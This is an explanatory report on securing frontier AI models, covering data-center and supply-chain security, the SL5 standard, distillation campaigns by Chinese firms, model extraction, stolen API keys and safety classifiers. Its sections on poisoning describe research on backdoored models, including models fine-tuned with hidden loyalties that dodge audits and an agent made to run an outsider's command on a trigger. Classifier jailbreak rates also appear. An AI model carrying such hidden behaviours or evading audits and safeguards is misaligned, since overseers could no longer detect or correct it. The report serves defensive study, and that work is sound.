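A developer that runs a model on its own servers can combine confidential computing with locked rooms, vetted technicians and limits on outbound data. RAND first lists confidential computing at SL4, and Gekker and colleagues intend the module for SL5.

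A developer that runs its model on a cloud provider's servers depends on that company's guards and staff. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* therefore treats the model owner, the data owner and the service provider as three separate parties. A cloud company has a reputation to lose and no obvious reason to attack its own customers, so confidential computing mainly has to stop a rogue employee or an intruder at the provider. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working on confidential inference with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic.

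Weights are hardest to protect on a server in a customer's building. The customer has the server for months, can open it in private, and controls the network that would carry stolen weights away, so the developer can't limit how much data leaves. The developer also can't see whether the customer is using the model to plan an attack or to train a rival. NVIDIA says its architecture protects the model from the data's owner and the platform's operator, but it relies on the kind of main processors that Chuang and colleagues broke into for under $1,000. Until processors with better memory encryption are available, a developer should put a model on a customer's premises only if it trusts that customer or could tolerate having the model stolen.

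## Securing the data center and the training run

Confidential computing protects weights only if nobody tampered with the chip before delivery and nobody can open the server afterwards, so it depends on the security of the developer's suppliers and the data center. It also can't stop someone from corrupting the training data.

### How an AI data center differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary data center runs many separate programs, such as websites and databases. In one that trains AI, thousands of chips work on a single calculation and constantly exchange results. Its closest relative is the scientific supercomputer, for which NIST already has security guidance. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST numbers SP 800-239, compare the two. They divide the data center into four zones:

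| Zone | What happens there | Main difference from a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Data preparation, training and inference | Far more AI chips, and a large, fast-changing set of AI software |
| Data storage | Storage of training data, checkpoints and models | Huge amounts of raw text, audio and video, often from outside sources |
| Access | Logins, data transfers and customers' requests | A gateway that passes outsiders' requests to the model |
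| Management | Settings, scheduling, monitoring and logs | More users and more activity to monitor |

The access zone changes most when a data center serves a model, because it then has to accept requests from strangers. A data center that only trains models avoids much of this exposure.

The draft lists 14 threats and challenges. Some, such as insiders, shared machines and floods of requests, affect any cloud company. Others come from the scale of AI training. One broken machine can halt a run that takes weeks. Hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, so the security team has to distinguish attacks from many ordinary faults. A defective chip can also get a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. An investigator who finds a wrong number therefore can't assume somebody tampered with it.

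The usual network defenses are also poorly suited to training clusters. A firewall normally inspects traffic entering or leaving the building. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, points out that the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside, often too fast for ordinary tools to inspect. An intruder who has taken over one machine might therefore reach the next undetected.

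Guo and Tomlinson make six recommendations:

- guard the access zone closely, and log requests and answers
- monitor who uses the data, models and machines
- verify every user, device and program, even inside the network, and base those checks on tamper-resistant hardware
- require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
- make training able to recover from faults without starting again
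- build security and its tests into the design from the start

This advice is sound, but too general for an operator to work out how much monitoring is enough or which attackers each measure should stop. It also covers only the computers, because NIST is dealing with the building, power, cooling and staff separately.

### Firmware and the management network

Most servers contain a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart, update and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system. The controllers share a management network, and an intruder on that network might be able to change how thousands of servers start up.

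The intruder could change firmware, the software built into chips and circuit boards. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so ordinary security programs may not notice the change. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Wiping the server, the usual remedy for an infection, may therefore not remove it.

FAI recommends treating the management network as one of the operator's most sensitive systems by isolating it, monitoring it where possible and vetting the companies that supply firmware. Stolen weights could also leave through this network, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts. Capping traffic only on the developer's main outgoing link would not close this route.

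### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that includes security staff from AI developers, data center operators and chip companies. In March 2026 it published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which has 43 controls in 10 families. Each control adds instructions to an entry in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A set of additions like this, called an overlay, lets a company that already uses the catalogue see what is new. Fourteen of the 43 controls concern purchasing and suppliers.

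The draft leaves out most of what SL5 would require and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of a decision to do so. Six months is enough to change settings and move staff, but only if the building, chips and vetted employees are already in place.

Under control SA-4, a developer writes security requirements for chips into its purchase contract, including memory that the rest of the server can't read and protection against someone opening the chip. The manufacturer has to design these features in before production, so a customer who asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. The task force finds that current commercial chips still don't meet these requirements.

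Under control SI-7(15), chips that hold weights may run only code with an approved digital signature. Signing each piece separately isn't enough, because an intruder might combine several harmless operations into a program that copies the weights. The task force suggests that the chips also check the order of operations, or run only larger bundles that engineers have tested as a whole.

Under control AC-4, all outside data goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned examples and other attacks on AI models, and people review what the software flags. The task force admits that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

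Under control SC-29, every link between buildings has two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product isn't enough to expose the traffic.

The rule with the largest effect on AI development requires the weights to stay on an isolated network inside a single building. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data has to travel on an encrypted drive. Some companies, however, are moving toward training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centers with its own fiber so that they can train together. Sites that share a training run normally exchange updates about as large as the model, and a single exchange could take months under a tight cap. The task force mentions carrying updates between sites by drive once a day, but calls the idea speculative. Unless somebody finds a better method, a developer may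 have to choose between SL5 and training across several sites.

### Walls, doors and radio signals

The task force adapts its rules for buildings from those that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. At least two authorized people must be inside at all times, and they escort everyone else, including repair technicians. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

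Working electronics give off faint radio signals and small changes in power use, from which a skilled attacker can sometimes work out an encryption key. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks for shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. IAPS thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this kind of eavesdropping, and notes that their secret designs make them hard for independent researchers to study. The task force hasn't decided whether racks in an already shielded room need the full 100 decibels, which it should settle before anyone orders thousands of them.

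### Suppliers of software, chips and data

A developer that guards its own building well can still install a tampered product from a supplier. In December 2022 attackers targeted PyTorch, a major software library for training AI models, with a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch relied on a package of the same name, so some users' computers installed the malicious one automatically. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. Guo and Tomlinson cite both cases and add that malicious models on Hugging Face have become much more common.

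A developer can keep its own copies of outside software packages, check their hashes and test each new version before using it. But this testing delays security patches, and AI has made known flaws quick to exploit. A reasonable compromise is to review security patches within hours and let all other updates wait.

Reading the code doesn't reliably expose a hidden attack. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) presents a backdoor, a hidden malicious function, disguised as ordinary parts of a model's code. Google's Gemini 3 Pro audited the code 20 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither found the backdoor. All 30 audits concerned the same attack, so they are weak evidence of how often AI reviewers miss backdoors in general. But the backdoor made training 13.8% slower, which a developer might have noticed if they knew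 how long training should take.

Tampered hardware is even harder to find. IAPS worries most about parts made in China, including electronics, cables, and cooling and power equipment, and wants governments to help move production elsewhere. That would give China fewer opportunities to tamper with parts, though a spy can still recruit someone at a factory in a friendly country. The task force wants developers to inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery.

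Random sampling is good at detecting a fault in every chip but bad at detecting a few altered chips. Suppose someone has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 50,000 and the developer inspects 500 at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − 0.99^10, or 10%. A developer that fears a targeted attack would do better to hide from its suppliers which chips will hold its most valuable weights.

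Guo and Tomlinson give examples of tampering with software and models but none of tampering with hardware. This may only mean that nobody has found or reported any. According to IAPS, OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone and had no links to a foreign government.

### Keeping a training run intact

Under clause (A) of the 2023 order, developers were to report how they protected the integrity of training. An intruder might tamper with the data, code or checkpoints to plant a hidden behavior, or to spoil the run and delay the developer by months. The developer could mistake this sabotage for an ordinary failure, since training runs also go wrong without interference.

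Digital signatures make it possible to detect later changes to files. The developer computes a hash of each data file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Before reading a file, the training software checks the signature, recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one on the list. The same method works for code and checkpoints. These checks show that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it, but not that it was clean when they approved it.

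Provenance records list where each file came from, which programs processed it and which training runs used it. If the developer later learns that someone had poisoned a website used in training, it can restart from the last checkpoint saved before the model saw that website's text. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also has developers record which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that they can check the data again when a better version appears.

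Reproducible builds help detect tampering on the build machine, which turns programmers' source code into the program that runs. An intruder on that machine could insert code that appears nowhere in the source. If two separate machines build the same source in exactly the same way, the results should be identical, and any difference is a reason to investigate. The comparison can't detect malicious code in the source itself, because both machines would build it into the same program.

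A developer can check the training itself by repeating a stretch of the run from a saved checkpoint on separate trusted machines and comparing the results. Rounding normally causes small differences, and a faulty chip may cause larger ones. If the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and repeats a random 3% of them, an intruder who interfered with 100 stretches would have about a 95% chance of being caught. An intruder who interfered with only one would have a 3% chance. The check adds about 3% to the computing bill. It can't reveal poisoned data, because repeating the training on the same data produces the same poisoned model.

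### How little tampered data can matter

Experiments suggest that a small number of bad documents can harm a model even when developers train it on a very large amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on far more clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data.

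*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could plant a complex behavior in a frontier model, because gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious danger and a 13-billion-weight model is small.

Two months later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that poisoned text can plant a more dangerous behavior, at least in small models. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on text of which 0.1% had been tampered with, then made them into agents that operate a computer. Although all the later training was clean, the largest model still ran an outsider's command when it met the trigger, at least once in 32 tries for 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest model. With a second kind of trigger, the largest model's figure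 was only about 10%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests, so a developer checking only test scores would have had no warning.

The two experiments don't establish how much poisoned data an attacker would need to affect a frontier model. If a fixed number of documents is enough, one person could write them. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, 0.1% of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would be 15.6 billion tokens, which would be much harder to insert unnoticed. Hu and colleagues found some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters.

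### How well detection works

Questioning a finished model is a poor way to find planted behavior. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage harmful acts that favored a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. Auditors who didn't know which politician to ask about detected the loyalty in none of their attempts, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they were told the name, their best method succeeded 17% of the time.

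Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI model that rated samples of the data found many of the poisoned examples, though it became less precise as the poisoned share fell to about 3%. A real attacker might need a far smaller share and could also disguise the examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that survived defenses applied to the data. Audits of the finished models also did poorly on the more complex planted behaviors.

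False alarms matter less in filtering training data than in monitoring employees. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10 million documents, too many for people to read. But the developer can discard them all, losing 1% of its data and leaving 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the 2025 experiment. This works only if the filter can recognize the attack, so the developer should also limit who can add data and keep clean checkpoints to return to.

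The developer also needs a plan for stopping a suspect training run. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, such as preserving evidence and strengthening containment before restarting. They are meant for incidents in which AI agents break rules without instructions from their operator or an attacker. A model poisoned by an attacker seems to fall outside their main definition, but much of the advice would still apply.

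### Whether existing standards are enough

FAI compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models, and found that they weren't designed for this purpose. The main gaps concern checkpoints, management networks, firmware, traffic between chips and leaking radio signals. FAI still considers the standards a good foundation and recommends adding overlays to them. IAPS wants a standard specifically for AI data centers that starts with current good practice and adds stricter levels later.

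An overlay with several levels would satisfy both proposals. Existing standards probably cover most of what a developer needs to stop amateurs and ordinary criminals. They are a poor guide to stopping state attackers, and a certificate under one of them is weak evidence that a data center could stop such attackers.

Having too many standards may be the more immediate danger, because an operator that had to satisfy them all might spend more time matching up their requirements than fixing its network. At a NIST workshop in July 2026, speakers presented the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, a framework from NIST's AI center, and a separate overlay for buildings.

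Researchers also disagree about how much security governments should require. A separate RAND study of government policy warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. IAPS argues that companies left alone will spend too little on security, because competitors and the public bear part of the damage from a theft. Both concerns are reasonable, and they point towards strict rules for the few data centers that hold the most capable models and lighter rules for everyone else.

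The SL5 standard doesn't estimate its own cost, but rough figures show which parts are likely to be expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time people, and the two-person rule doubles this to 8.4. At an assumed $250,000 a year per person, ten such posts would cost $21 million a year. If security work delayed the opening of a data center with 100,000 AI chips by a month, and each chip were worth $2 an hour in use, the delay would cost about $144 million, nearly seven times the guards' yearly cost.

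Planning early therefore matters more than saving on staff. Shielding and interlocking doors cost much less to include in a new building than to add to one full of running machines, and operators are now putting up many new buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI begins to automate AI research. A developer that opens an ordinary data center this year and decides in 2028 that it needs SL5 may have to build another one.

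## Copying and misuse through the public interface

A developer that reached SL5 could still lose part of its model's value, because customers can train other models on the answers it sells. Neither this practice, called distillation, nor misuse through an account requires a copy of the weights.

### How answers become training data

Distillation usually takes four steps:

1. The copier collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing bugs in code.
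2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student assigns a probability to each token of the teacher's answer, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

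where *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the teacher's first token, and so on. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises that chance to 50%, the token adds only 0.7.

A company distilling its own model can train the new model on the probabilities the original assigned to every possible token. An API customer usually sees only the output token, so each answer provides less training information and the customer needs more answers.

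Copiers particularly want reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer, because a student model can learn from them how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of its models' reasoning. Copiers can also use the teacher model to grade answers, and a student can learn from those grades by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude models grade answers against a marking scheme.

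### What the copy gains and lacks

Distillation doesn't replace the rest of training, because the copier still has to build a capable model of its own before another model's answers are much use. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one company over three months of 2026. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost about $3.8 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs to develop.

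Sources disagree about how good the copies are. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April 2026 memo that copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own experiments found distillation can strengthen a student in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about them. Both could be right, since a student might improve broadly and still trail its teacher. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model puts it three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. A company that copied would probably show such a lag, but so would one that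 did its own research with fewer chips.

The copy also lacks most of the teacher's safeguards. Some are filters that run separately from the teacher on the developer's servers, so training on the teacher's answers doesn't reproduce them. The student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included the teacher's refusals, but whoever is copying the model has little reason to keep them.

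### The campaigns developers reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

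Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
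| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

These counts probably overstate how much training data the companies got. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest would have served only to answer customers. The practice also exposed customers' data. One engineer's requests contained working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

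Providers can recognize such a campaign when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and become active at the same time. Anthropic traced some of Moonshot's traffic through details that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. It identified MiniMax partly by timing, because MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

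Other developers have reported distillation. Anthropic's report mentions warnings from OpenAI since early 2025 and a Google threat tracker published in 2026. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed, but the company is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind the figures.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warned of large-scale distillation by AI companies based in China. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their model development. The firms allegedly reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, services that resell many models, and a gray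 market of proxies known as transfer stations.

The advisory strengthens Anthropic's claims because it covers several American developers and comes from agencies with their own sources, but some of its details are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the advisory doesn't say so. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for people to download and build on.

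The agencies also write that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence for this, and that knowing about the campaigns would be a weaker charge than directing them.

The advisory recommends that developers:

- look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that hit their maximum usage at once
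- subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data
- share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and resellers

The second recommendation is the most contentious. SecureWorld explains that the agencies advise against telling a suspected distiller about the change, because the distiller would then switch accounts. An honest company that sends many similar requests could therefore get worse answers without knowing why. Asking a suspected customer to prove its identity first would be fairer, because an honest one can pass the check and complain if the developer gets it wrong.

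### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, in its September report.

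In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Fable 5 had been available before its suspension on June 12, and July 1 was the day Anthropic restored access after the export-control dispute. Moonshot could also have used Fable's answers in only the last stage of training, which takes much less time than training a model from scratch.

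Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some credited K3's technical innovations. In the September advisory, the agencies repeated that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 but did not show how they know. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly describes requests to its Opus models. It is therefore fairly likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but much less certain that K3 depended on Fable 5.

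China's Commerce Ministry responded on behalf of the whole industry. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry rejects the American claims as lacking evidence and legal basis. It also calls them a double standard, saying that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, but names none. The double-standard charge has some force for another reason. A February article in Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training.

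Whether "theft" is the right word depends on what a particular company did. Training on another model's answers is ordinary practice when that model's developer allows it. Doing so against the terms of service is a breach of contract only if the company accepted those terms. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, so SenseTime may never have had a contract with Anthropic to break. Using stolen credit cards and other people's API keys is fraud regardless of what the buyer does with the answers. This is the strongest part of the American case.

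Trade secret law is a less certain basis for a claim, because it generally lets people study a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. Export law doesn't fit well either. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) in June that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". The reports that the 2023 order planned to require from cloud companies also would not have covered these campaigns, since they concerned training on rented machines, not questions sent to a finished model.

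### Recovering weights from answers

Distillation imitates a model's behavior, while model extraction uses a model's answers to work out its weights. In 2024, researchers used extraction to recover one layer of some commercial models for under $20.

Their method uses a quirk of the last layer, which turns a list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. Each list of scores is a mixture of the same few thousand patterns. Someone who collects enough of these lists can count the patterns with standard matrix methods, which reveals how wide the network is. The patterns also give the layer's weights, apart from a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's answers.

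In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide, respectively. They also found the width of the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

Learning a network's width, a trade secret, might save a competitor some experiments, but the last layer is a small part of a large model. In a network 10,000 numbers wide with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer has a billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers, because their outputs pass through further steps that don't reduce to simple mixtures.

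The attack relied on APIs that reported the probabilities of likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The fixes the researchers had proposed included forbidding the use of both features in one request and adding random noise to the reported numbers. Noise makes the probabilities less useful to customers for judging how confident a model is.

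### Stolen keys, hijacked models and false identities

A customer of the API, unlike a thief with a stolen copy, has to get past the model's refusals on every request while the developer watches. Many abusers therefore try to hide their identity, and one of the easiest ways is to use someone else's access.

An API key is a long password that software sends with each request. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from companies they broke into, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests look to the developer as if they come from a known, paying customer. The company whose key was stolen is often better placed to notice the misuse, if it sets a spending limit and checks how its keys are being used.

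Other attackers look for models that companies run on their own servers and have left open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy of such a server, which logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people scanning for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. One set of instructions told the hijacked model to find new targets, steal databases and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The server's owner pays for the computing, and the attacker has no account that an AI company could ban.

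Abusers also open accounts under false names, often through the same proxy services that distillers use. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that had used them to build more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, 4,700 invented personas run by Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people who believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. No single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a filter that checks conversations one at a time would have found little to flag.

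### Why a limit on each account fails

A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. It works well against heavy use by a single customer. If a developer allows 1,000 requests a day and a distiller wants 10 million answers, collecting them through one account would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

In June, Anthropic attributed 25,000 accounts to Alibaba. That campaign made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily send. With the same number of accounts working at that rate, the distiller would have its 10 million answers in just over two weeks, and each account would use less than 3% of its allowance. Cutting the limit to 20 a day would extend the job to 20 days and make the service useless for many honest customers.

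The developer does better if it can tell which accounts belong together. It might link them by payment card, network address, timing or similar prompts, and then apply the limit of 1,000 a day to the whole group. If the accounts it fails to link carry on at 26 requests a day, the campaign takes:

| Accounts linked | Requests per day | Time for 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650,000 | 15 days |
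| 80% | 131,000 | 76 days |
| 99% | 7,500 | 3.7 years |

The distiller could respond by sending the full 1,000 requests a day from each of the 250 unlinked accounts, which would let it finish in 40 days. But an account that jumps from 26 requests a day to 1,000 is easy to spot, so the distiller has to choose between speed and staying hidden. It can also open new accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

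Linking also produces mistakes. Five hundred students on a university network may share an address, and a joint limit of 1,000 would leave each of them two requests a day. A link is therefore a better reason for a closer look or an identity check than for an automatic cap. Each developer also sees only its own customers, while a proxy service may spread its traffic over several companies. The advisory's call for shared intelligence therefore makes sense, but SecureWorld notes that nobody has said who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

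### What filters catch, and whom they refuse by mistake

A classifier is a smaller model that checks each request, and often the answer as it is generated, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. The developer chooses how strict the classifier is. A stricter setting blocks more abuse but also more harmless questions.

For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a model on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past its safeguards. Adding classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In a public trial of the improved system in February 2025, four of 339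 participants got through all eight levels.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation. A quick check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more careful check. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. For a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that means about 5,000 wrongful refusals, compared with 38,000 at the 2025 rate. Most customers will never see one, but a biologist or a security engineer may run into them every week.

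A 4.4% success rate would be poor protection if attackers could keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 89%. Closing an account after three blocked attempts would cut the chance to 13%, but an abuser with 20 accounts would still have a chance above 90%. The classifier therefore has to be combined with account bans and some way to stop the same person from coming back. One company preparing to distill Claude sent it over 12,000 trial requests for its hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

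Some harmful work also looks just like useful work. Anthropic's September report describes two researchers who redesigned toxins with Claude's help. The company's biology classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons and the same research can lead to painkillers. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine a scientist's intentions, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted.

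### Identity checks and tiered access

Under tiered access, anyone can use a model for most things, but its riskiest abilities are open only to people who have shown who they are and why they need access. A hospital laboratory might get answers about viruses that the same model would refuse an anonymous account. Honest specialists then face fewer wrongful refusals, and the developer has fewer users to watch closely. Anthropic reports that it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

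Weaker models can be misused too. Anthropic found that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about making bird flu better adapted to mammals. Classifiers had blocked this work on the company's stronger models, so all of it took place on two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. The company was assessing harm done by its own product, but its estimate is plausible for models of that age.

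Checking every customer's identity would be slow and would drive away people with good reasons for privacy. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or a connection from an unsupported country, and bans the accounts of customers who don't provide it. A forged document may pass this check, and someone with a key stolen from a verified customer can avoid it. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep no record of their requests, which protects their secrets but leaves investigators with little to examine. One platform that served virologists in unsupported countries had such an agreement. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

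That platform also sent the questions Claude refused to a competitor's model. Zhipu did something similar when it wanted training data on hacking. It first tried Fable 5 but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then collected answers from Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another American company, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought weaker.

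## Checking that a developer's security works

Zhipu's staff could judge American companies' safeguards by sending questions to their models. Outsiders can't test the protection around a company's model weights that way, so they mostly depend on the developer's own description. To check that description, they need to know which attackers the developer intends to stop, and then look for evidence that its defenses would stop them.

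### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties security to what a model can do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company keeps in place a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy sets out more ambitious measures for a model that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. These include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious insiders. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8.

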